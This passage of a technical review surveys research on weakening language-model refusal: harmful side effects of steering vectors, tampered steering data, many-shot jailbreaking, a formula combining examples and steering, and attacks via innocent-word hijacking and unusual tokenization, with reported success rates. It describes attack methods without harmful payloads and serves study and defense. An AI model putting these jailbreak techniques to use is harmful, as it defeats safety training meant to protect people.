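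Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. The paper gives conflicting counts of the features that broke refusal on at least five, with 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. The average rate is compatible with either. The worst feature broke refusal on 35 of the 100 requests. The most harmful features had innocuous labels. One referred to verbs expressing possibility, and another to providing a list of options. Some answers began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content, so a developer who read only the first line could mistake them for refusals.

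Steering with a feature that made the model comply with a request in one category of harm was usually only slightly more likely than average to do so in another. A developer therefore can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests. This weak transfer also limits how useful any single vector is to an attacker, but combining several random vectors raised compliance with new requests about fourfold on average, with large differences between models.

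### When the developer steers and the attacker only types

When a developer steers a model for its users, this can also help attackers who have text-only access. That is a more practical danger than attackers adding harmless vectors themselves, because an attacker who can add vectors would do better to remove refusal directly. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested the developer's case with two vectors built from harmless data.

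The first vector was the direction from refusal to compliance, extracted from 100 ordinary instructions that were each paired with an opening that refused and one that complied. The second was the difference in mean activations between instructions with and without a request for JSON. Both vectors had the intended effect. On Gemma-7B, for instance, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

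The table shows attack success rates in percent on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. The last three columns add Composition-of-Principles, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers.

| Model | Plain request, unsteered | Plain, JSON vector | Plain, compliance vector | Attack, unsteered | Attack, JSON vector | Attack, compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
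| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 77.0 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.5 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.2 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 71.0 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

The compliance vector is in effect a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its side effect is not very surprising. The side effect matters because developers want to reduce needless refusals, and the usual checks may miss it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that steering against over-refusal largely preserved fluency and related behaviour on ordinary tests, but consistently failed to preserve related behaviour when the kind of input changed.

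JSON steering is the cleaner test, because the data used to build its vector had nothing to do with refusal. It still led Llama-3-8B to answer a fifth of plainly worded harmful requests. The evidence from other attacks is weaker. Xiong and colleagues also ran two older automated attacks on Llama-2-7B, where the JSON vector raised success rates from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%. That test used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to two and three requests.

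### Vectors for traits

Steering can also strengthen refusal by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors made by Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used method. The model reads a multiple-choice question about a trait twice, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations from the two readings, taken over many such questions.

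The audit covered nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models on JailbreakBench requests, both alone and with two simple jailbreak templates, one that forbids the wording of a refusal and one that tells the model how to begin its answer. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, compared with no steering. Most of the large shifts occurred when a template was used. On plain requests, the change was typically under 15 points.

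A trait's name is a poor guide to how its steering vector will affect refusal. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect of a more obliging model. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful, and so did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. The latter also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests.

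### Tampered steering data

People share steering vectors online, along with the example texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) shows that someone can tamper with those texts so that an apparently harmless vector also suppresses refusal.

The experiments used four harmless steering goals: answers in Spanish, in French, in lower case or with bold text. In the example texts for each goal, about 4–6% of the tokens were replaced, mostly with near-synonyms, and the replacements were chosen so that the resulting vector would also weaken refusal. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the tampered vectors reached attack success rates of 20% to 55%, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than untampered vectors at the same strength. For most combinations of model and goal, the tampered vector still produced the intended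 language or formatting about as well as the untampered one.

Ordinary precautions do little against this. A user who tries the vector on harmless prompts sees it working normally. Recomputing it from the published texts gives the same vector, because the tampering is in the texts themselves. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit 960 tampered texts for signs of harm or manipulation, it flagged 17.

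The untampered vectors in this experiment did fairly little harm, with success rates below 11% in seven of the eight combinations, so a vector for a language or a format doesn't always weaken refusal much.

### Why harmless steering weakens refusal

The simplest explanation is that these vectors overlap with the refusal direction. If a sycophancy vector points partly against that direction, adding it also weakens refusal. The audit's correlations fit this explanation well. Under the template that dictates how the answer begins, attack success was lower for vectors that pointed more towards refusal, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. However, each correlation is based on only nine vectors, and the smallest model showed this pattern only under the other conditions.

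Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the effect by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction and steering with the remainder. The average change in attack success shrank by only about 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore predicts the effect much better than it explains it. The vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may rebuild the removed component.

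The same subtraction worked far better against deliberate tampering. Aidakhmetov and colleagues altered their vectors to weaken refusal, giving them a cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.59 with the direction that suppresses it. The untampered vectors were nearly perpendicular to that direction, with similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. Removing the refusal direction eliminated about 82% of the added attack success. In a test on one combination, an attacker who kept the similarity low to avoid detection regained at most 9% of it. Deliberate overlap is therefore enough to break refusal, but most of the harm from the audit's trait vectors must come through something the single direction doesn't capture.

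Other experiments also count against overlap as a general explanation. The 30 most harmful features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had an average similarity of 0.027 to the refusal direction, about what one would expect of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in three models and measured the effects on a list of 67 behaviours. They found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They used borderline requests rather than jailbreaks, which may be why their result differs from the audit's. They also found a more basic problem with using similarity as a predictor. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it more open about its uncertainty, but steering it towards openness about uncertainty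 made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict these opposite effects.

The missing component may still be a single direction, but not the standard refusal direction. In a follow-up to the audit, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) trained a direction whose removal from a steering vector would restore refusal while keeping the intended trait. Steering had raised Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 10.8%, while removing the trained direction lowered it to 2.3% and kept the intended effect. On two Qwen models, the rate fell below that of the unsteered model. Removing a harmful component wouldn't by itself make a model safer than it was before steering, and the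 training rewarded extra refusal, so the edit probably also added some protection.

Xiong and colleagues emphasise the first tokens of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect. They had steered and unsteered models process the same harmful answers and compared the models' next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was largest at the first few tokens and then levelled off. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a vector would change the opening of the answer whether it cancelled the refusal signal or disrupted the model's computation. The comparison also measures only how much the probabilities changed, not whether refusal words became less likely. The other causes could weaken refusal by changing the first tokens, so this change is better understood as an intermediate step than as a separate cause.

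General disruption would explain why random vectors can weaken refusal. A large enough push in any direction would disrupt the computation behind refusal, so adding a vector and subtracting it should both weaken refusal, whereas under the overlap explanation they should have opposite effects. The audit mostly found opposite effects, including for traits that strengthened refusal. Li and Kasneci found that the harm to their Qwen models came mainly from one sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, both signs made several attacks more successful, which looks more like disruption. Random vectors also broke refusal in that model.

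Disruption alone does not reliably produce compliance, though. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reversed steering vectors to weaken refusal and isolated the part in directions of high curvature, where the effect of a push changes quickly as the push grows. Used alone, this part was the least effective jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B refused every request, and Qwen2.5-7B fully complied with 2% and gave incoherent partial answers to another 40%. Removing this part from the vector weakened refusal more than using the whole vector. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, although an average over borderline requests could hide occasional failures like those Korznikov's team counted.

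Together, the sign test and the subtraction test suggest that refusal weakens for more than one reason. In the Qwen models, most of the effect depends on the vector's direction, which overlaps only slightly with the standard refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, disruption probably adds to the effect. A developer who checks vectors against the refusal direction can therefore catch the kind of tampering tried so far, but a vector that passes may still weaken refusal.

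## Examples in the prompt as evidence, and how they compare with steering

Someone who can only type text can't add a steering vector, but they can fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. With enough examples, some chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. One 2026 paper fits a single formula to both such examples and steering, while another from the same year proves that a prompt will almost never put a model in exactly the internal state that steering does.

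### Many-shot jailbreaking

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next English word even if nothing in the prompt mentions translation. Users teach models formats and labelling schemes this way.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability to get around refusal training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of compliant answers to harmful questions. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered at the end, and sent everything as a single query. The examples are a clear case of token contamination, because the model refuses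 the same final question without them. The basic version of the attack needs a programming interface, since chat websites did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts tested, at nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer as if they had the trait.

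The examples did not have to match the subject of the final question. When that question was about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. The models apparently picked up something more general than a subject, perhaps that the assistant in this conversation answers everything. This matters for misuse because attackers don't need to write examples containing the dangerous information they lack.

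### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how improbable a harmful answer was, as well as how often one appeared. Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, −log P, which is zero when the model is certain to give the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. It picks up changes in a model that still refuses nearly every time. Averaged over many questions, it followed

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

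where n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further examples take effect, and K is the level that remains however many there are. If K is zero, taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α.

The researchers changed the format of the examples by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the line without changing its slope much. They seemed to make the attack somewhat more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats. As the number of examples grew, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones.

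In-context learning on harmless tasks, including logic puzzles and trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, in which case it would be hard to block the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. The evidence is weak, though, because many unrelated processes follow power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α and needed fewer examples.

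### What further safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues then tracked how the curve changed during training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C, so a harmful answer became less likely when there were few examples, but neither reduced α. The researchers also trained models on the attack itself, teaching them to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. In tests with up to thirty examples, the curve again had a higher starting level and much the same slope.

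If K = 0 in the formula, reaching a given level L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so training that doubles C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α). For illustration, that is 4 times as many if α = 0.5 and 32 times as many if α = 0.2. Such training could prevent the attack on a model that accepts only short prompts, but the protection shrinks as context windows grow. Other jailbreaks can also undo it. When each example included an instruction to begin with words of agreement, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. Optimised suffixes helped the attack greatly when there were no examples and much less when there were many.

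In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did flatten the slope by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks ending in a proper refusal, and others were ordinary chats and number-sequence tasks. On three of four test sets, additional examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. At the longest prompts, with 28 or 48 examples, the original model answered appropriately between 3% and 79% of the time, depending on the test set and the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 96% of the time. The fine-tuned model also learned a new task from harmless examples as well as the original did, which suggests that resistance to these attacks need not weaken in-context learning.

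Panickssery had also worked on the earlier study. She and Ackerman attribute the different outcome to their training data, which included attacks with made-up role labels. But their prompts were at most 8,192 tokens long, and on the fourth test set they projected that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples. The experiment shows that training can change the slope in one small model over a fairly short range, but the same method might not work for a model that processes hundreds of thousands of tokens.

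### Newer models

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent success rates for many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests. The attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, although its curves for the two small models reach those rates only at 64 and 256 examples. With 256 examples, the rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

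The larger models were clearly harder to break this way but not immune, and attack success rates on them were still rising with the number of examples. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 36% and 100% of the time, so a low many-shot rate is weak evidence of a model's resistance to other uses of context. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and these rates may not apply to their replacements.

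### One formula for examples and steering

A power law describes how examples accumulate, but it leaves out steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put both into one equation by treating the model as if it were weighing evidence. Let c be a behaviour, such as answering like a psychopath, and c′ its absence. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

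log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour, which is zero when the behaviour has a 50% chance of occurring and positive when the chance is higher. On the right, the first term, denoted b, is the log-odds before the model reads any examples, and the second is the evidence the examples supply.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. In practice later examples add less, so suppose the nth one adds A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total is then roughly

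∫₀ᴺ A·n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)]·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A / (1 − α).

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the behaviour has its own direction d in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, and that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's components, w·h plus a constant. Replacing h with h + md raises the log-odds by m(w·d). Writing a for w·d, steering at strength m contributes a·m. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the model's prior belief and examples as evidence. Putting the three terms together gives

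log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

(The paper's signs vary from one equation to another. In the form given here, more examples and more positive steering both make the behaviour more likely.)

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting them to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point,

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

provided that a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the behaviour is already the more likely outcome with no examples at all.

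### A worked example

With the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), they reach zero at N = 36 examples.

| Steering strength m | Probability with no examples | Probability with 16 examples | Examples needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 64 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4 |

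The effects of the two interventions add in log-odds, not in probability. With no examples in the prompt, moving m from 0 to 1 raises the probability by less than two percentage points, which a small test could easily miss. With 16 examples, the same change raises it from 0.12 to 0.50. If refusal works this way, a developer could test a steering vector on plain requests and find almost no harm, even though the vector made the model much easier to jailbreak with text. The JSON vector that Xiong and colleagues tested raised the success of a text attack, but it also had a large effect on plain requests. Nobody has fitted this formula to such data.

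In the formula, safety training that only makes b more negative delays the crossover but doesn't remove it. With b = −12, the unsteered model in the example crosses over at 144 examples. This delay resembles what Anil and colleagues found, while Ackerman and Panickssery's flattened curves look more like the effect of a smaller γ. The comparison is loose because neither study estimated these quantities.

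### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. For half the questions, the answer that matched the persona was "no", so a model could not score well just by agreeing.

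The prompts held up to 128 earlier questions with persona-matching answers. The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples at 29 steering strengths. For each number of examples, they drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability of the matching answer. They then fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona. To check the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results there. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the predicted crossover points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. A test on Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, also gave a correlation of 0.98.

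These figures are high, but the test was fairly easy. The model had already been fitted to data from the same persona at other steering strengths, so most of the predictions were interpolations on a smooth surface. Much of that surface lies close to 0 or 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit well. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and may not predict the result for any single prompt.

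The derivation is less rigorous than the formula's fit to the data suggests. It assumes that the negative log-probability of the nth answer, −log p, falls as a power of n, as Anil and colleagues observed. But in the final formula, −log p eventually falls faster than any power of N, which contradicts that assumption. The formula is therefore better read as a well-motivated curve than as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

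Several limits matter more for jailbreaks:

- None of the tests used harmful requests. Answering "yes" to an unpleasant statement takes one token, whereas complying with a harmful request means writing a long answer and not turning back partway through.
- The steering term fails at large strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held up to a strength of about 3 for the three malign personas and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond that, the probability drifted to 0.5, as if the model were guessing, even with many examples in the prompt.
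- In phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect. The researchers could not tell whether the model represents the personas differently or their method had failed to find the right vectors.

One exploratory result also fits poorly with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers recomputed the psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained examples. Adding just one example changed the vector's direction sharply. When the vectors were scaled to equal length, the new ones also steered the model less well than the original.

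### What a prompt does to the activations

The formula predicts probabilities, so it could be accurate even if examples and steering worked through different parts of the model. Researchers have compared activations directly to find out whether they do.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of steering that the model carries out on itself. The researchers took a response that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran it through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the instruction's effect at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token, so it imitates a prompt poorly. The researchers also trained interventions whose strength depended on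 each token's activation, and these worked better than constant vectors on three benchmarks.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering can exactly reproduce the effect of a prompt. Their answer covers one attention head at one layer. The head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one for each earlier token. Suppose the prompt gains an extra token with weight a₂ and vector v₂. The head would give the same output without it if an existing token, with weight a₁ and vector v₁, instead had

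weight a₁ + a₂ and vector (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

If the head's weight matrices meet a certain condition, some change to the existing token's activation achieves both. The match is exact for the activation used to construct it and for a family of related activations. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The result means that steering can sometimes stand in for text, but Zhu and Zhu do not show the reverse, or that a whole model can be matched this way.

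### The proof that prompts cannot match steering exactly

For the safety of a closed model, the opposite direction is the important one, because an outsider has only text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt produces the activation that steering produces. (A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space.) Their proof has four premises:

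- A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another.
- Its activations are a real-analytic function of its weights, which means that around every point a power series gives the function's exact value. This holds when the model's MLPs use smooth functions such as tanh or GELU.
- A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random have probability 0 of landing in such a set.
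- Two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues had proved this in 2025 for transformers with random initial weights, and had shown that a finite amount of training by gradient descent preserves it.

Now take a steered prompt s and any candidate prompt s′, and measure the squared distance between their activations:

g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Here r′ is the natural activation from s′, r is the activation from s just before the vector is added, and v is the steering vector. The candidate matches only if g = 0. At v = 0, g is the distance between the activations of two unsteered prompts, which by the fourth premise is not always zero. Since g is a real-analytic function of the weights and the vector, and is not zero everywhere, the probability that g = 0 for a random choice of weights and vector is 0. There are countably many candidates, so the probability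 that any of them matches is also 0.

Real steering vectors are not random, since a difference-in-means vector depends on the model's weights. For this case, Mishra and colleagues constructed weights at which g is above zero, assuming only that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and wording. The rest of the argument is unchanged. They also considered a vector chosen to make the steered activations match those from some prompt at one token position. This is possible, but the activations almost surely differ at the next position.

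The theorems concern vectors added to activations and do not directly cover ablation. The same conclusion seems likely for ablation, because an ablated activation is exactly perpendicular to the refusal direction and a natural one would hardly ever be. The theorems also assume exact real numbers. Computers round, so there are only finitely many possible activations, and a steered activation could in principle match a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave that case open, although their experiments gave similar results on a heavily rounded model.

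### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in practice, using Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model away from refusing ten harmful requests, and towards an "evil" persona on ten other questions.

One search used SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs text from activations. Starting at the first position, it tries every token in the vocabulary, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original request back, which the model refused as usual.

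The activation at the first position depends on only one token, so the search compared the steered activation only with activations from single tokens. Its failure therefore rules out prompts that line up with the original position by position, but not a longer prompt with other text before the request.

The other search tested longer prompts with many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers placed up to 64 harmful questions, with answers from the steered model, before the test request. They then measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones on the same request and response. If examples had the same effect on activations as steering, this distance should have shrunk as more examples were added. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they were added, even as the attack success rate rose. In the other two models, it stayed roughly flat or grew.

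The rise in attack success is doubtful, because the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. In one sample with 64 examples in the prompt, Llama answered a request for a hacking program with a plan for promoting network security. The long prompts may have made the answers of models this small less coherent rather than making the models more likely to comply.

### Why an exact mismatch settles little

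The theorems follow from their premises, but an exact mismatch is almost automatic. Prompts correspond to separate points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions (hundreds in the smallest models), so almost any shift of an activation will miss all of them. The fourth premise is that no two prompts ever share an activation. A harmful request would then have a different activation from the same request with "please" in front of it, but a model will normally refuse both, so different internal states can produce the same behaviour.

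One of Mishra and colleagues' own tests shows that a model can produce identical output from different activations. They put the text of a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones. This is not a useful jailbreak, because the copied answer was already in the prompt.

The safety question is whether a prompt can bring the activations close enough to the steered ones, in the respects that later layers use, to produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work, and the total distance they measured is not enough to answer the question. Suppose steering moves an activation 3 units along the refusal direction. A set of examples might move it the same 3 units, but also 10 units in perpendicular directions, because the examples bring in new subjects and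 a new format. The result would lie 10 units from the steered activation, compared with 3 units for the unsteered one, even though the examples had reduced the refusal signal by the same amount as steering.

Chen and colleagues found a pattern like this when they plotted activations of harmful requests on two axes fitted to separate harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the points moved steadily from the harmful side to the harmless side as the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. The plot shows only changes along those two axes, so the total distance could still have grown. It also doesn't show whether the harmful content of the examples or just their length caused the movement.

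Chen and colleagues go further and argue that reading N harmful examples is equivalent to briefly fine-tuning the model on them. But their key equation defines the new activation as the result of a fine-tuning step and then approximates it, so they work out what would follow if examples acted like training without establishing that examples do.

Mishra and colleagues call the account of Bigelow and colleagues a useful abstraction, but present their own result as evidence against it. The result and the account conflict only if the shared formula is meant to describe the same internal process. The formula could correctly predict how often a behaviour appears even if no prompt reproduces a steered activation.

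### From white-box success to black-box risk

A successful steering attack shows that refusal training left the harmful ability in place and that changing the activations is enough to release it. This is already a practical risk for open-weight models, because attackers can change their activations directly. The attack does not show whether any text would have a similar effect on a closed model. Some text does lower the refusal signal, as the optimised suffix did in Qwen 1.8B, but researchers found this by testing text, not by steering.

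A model can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the other. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that forces the first word of the model's answer. They used 572 harmful requests, again counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. On Llama-3-8B, the forced word raised the success rate from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. They then tested a version of the model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for hostile changes to its activations. On this version, the forced word succeeded 0% of the time and steering 91%.

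The steering results alone would make these two models look about equally unsafe, although one of them resisted the forced word completely. The 0% result comes from a single attack, so other text might still jailbreak that model. This comparison supports Mishra and colleagues' recommendation that benchmarks report white-box and black-box results separately. A low success rate for steering would be more reassuring, but a jailbreak could still work through a mechanism the vector doesn't affect.

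## Requests whose harmful meaning the model understands but does not refuse

Many-shot prompts leave the harmful question unchanged and surround it with examples of compliance. Other attacks change the request itself by translating the text into another language, splitting it into unusual tokens, giving an innocent word a harmful meaning, or dropping the words that usually mark a request as harmful. Such an attack works if the model understands enough of the request to give a useful answer but does not refuse.

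A model that answers a harmful request may understand the subject without representing the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm and answer anyway. The answer alone rarely shows which happened, but activations can help because models have separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. If the harmfulness signal is strong and the refusal signal is weak, the model recognised the harm and answered. If both are weak, it probably missed the harm. A test also has to rule out that the model failed to understand the request, since that can lead to either a refusal or a useless answer.

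### An innocent word with a harmful meaning

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a contaminated token. The attacker writes sentences about something dangerous, replaces its name throughout with an innocent word, and then asks a question using that word. The method also works with harmless subjects. After sentences about people baking, decorating and slicing a "zebra", ChatGPT gave a cake recipe when asked for a tutorial on making a zebra.

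Such a request is harmless without the earlier sentences, so removing them does not test for contamination. Researchers can instead compare it with the same request in plain words, which the model should refuse.

Yona and colleagues used two methods to trace the change in meaning. The first, the logit lens, takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. In one example on Llama-3-70B, the activation at the innocent word decoded to the harmful word from layer 55 onwards. The activation at the preceding word did so from layer 40, though this may only mean that the model was predicting the harmful word as the next word. The logit lens showed no such change in Llama-3.1-8B.

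The second method, Patchscopes, copies an activation into a separate prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. The word the model outputs indicates what the activation represents. The researchers applied this method to Llama-3-8B and averaged the results over 29 harmful requests. In the early layers, the activation mostly produced the innocent word, and in the later layers the harmful one.

They tested the attack on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset, after simplifying each to a single harmful concept. Their "attack success rate" is an average score from a judge called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is, so a rate of 31% does not mean that 31% of requests succeeded. The attack scored 75% on Llama-3.3-70B with a single context sentence, compared with 28% for asking directly. It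 scored 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1.

Those three commercial models date from 2024. Yona and colleagues give individual demonstrations for newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but report no rates for them. Some of the demonstrations also specified how the answer should begin, which can by itself make a model less likely to refuse.

### Whether the refusal check comes too early

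Yona and colleagues suspect that the model's refusal check happens before the new meaning has formed. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal direction works best at layer 12, where Patchscopes still shows the word's innocent meaning. They compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a file but uses it only after someone has changed it.

Other experiments make the timing explanation plausible. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on 32 harmful prompts that replaced the harmful component of Llama-3.1-8B's activations with a benign one. The model complied with 91% of the prompts when the replacement was made at layer 14, but with only 16% at layer 17, even though harmful and benign prompts were most clearly separated at layer 17. The decision to refuse may therefore depend on what the model represents around layer 14, and later changes may have less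 effect. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in the same model are most similar near layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, so a harmful meaning that forms late may do less to trigger refusal.

Neither experiment tested hijacked words, and the case for an early check has several gaps. Yona and colleagues chose the 29 requests because the attack had worked on them, so there is no comparison with requests that the model refused. If timing is the cause, the harmful meaning should form earlier in the refused requests. Late formation also can't be the whole explanation, because the model takes time to process ordinary harmful requests too. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average alignment of harmful prompts with a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32.

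Yona and colleagues did not run a causal test, which would copy the word's late, harmful activation into an earlier layer and check whether the model then refuses. They offer a second explanation, that the activation mixes the two meanings, with enough of the harmful one to guide the answer but not enough to trigger refusal. Results from the Gemma 3 family fit this explanation. The smallest models took the innocent word literally, while the larger ones needed few sentences to pick up the new meaning and began to refuse when given many. Timing could explain this too, if extra sentences make the harmful meaning form sooner.

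Some of the models eventually recognised the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 gave steps for counterfeiting and then added that it could not provide such instructions. A DeepSeek model ended its answer with a warning that the activity was illegal. But each model already had its own explicit answer in the context by then, so these remarks don't show that it recognised the harm before it started answering. Measuring the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request would help to show whether it did, whereas Patchscopes shows only how the model interpreted one word.

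### The same text in unusual tokens

A harmful request can also avoid refusal without any change to its wording. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, normally splits a string in only one way, but the model's vocabulary allows many others. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also valid tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested whether these alternative splits weaken refusal.

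The researchers first tested whether models could still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways. Accuracy on a small set of multiple-choice questions fell gradually as the splits moved further from the usual one, so the models still understood much of the text when the splits were moderately unusual. The researchers then searched for splits of harmful requests that made the model more likely to begin its response by complying. On AdvBench, the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 on Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.015 to 0.214 on OLMo 2 7B.

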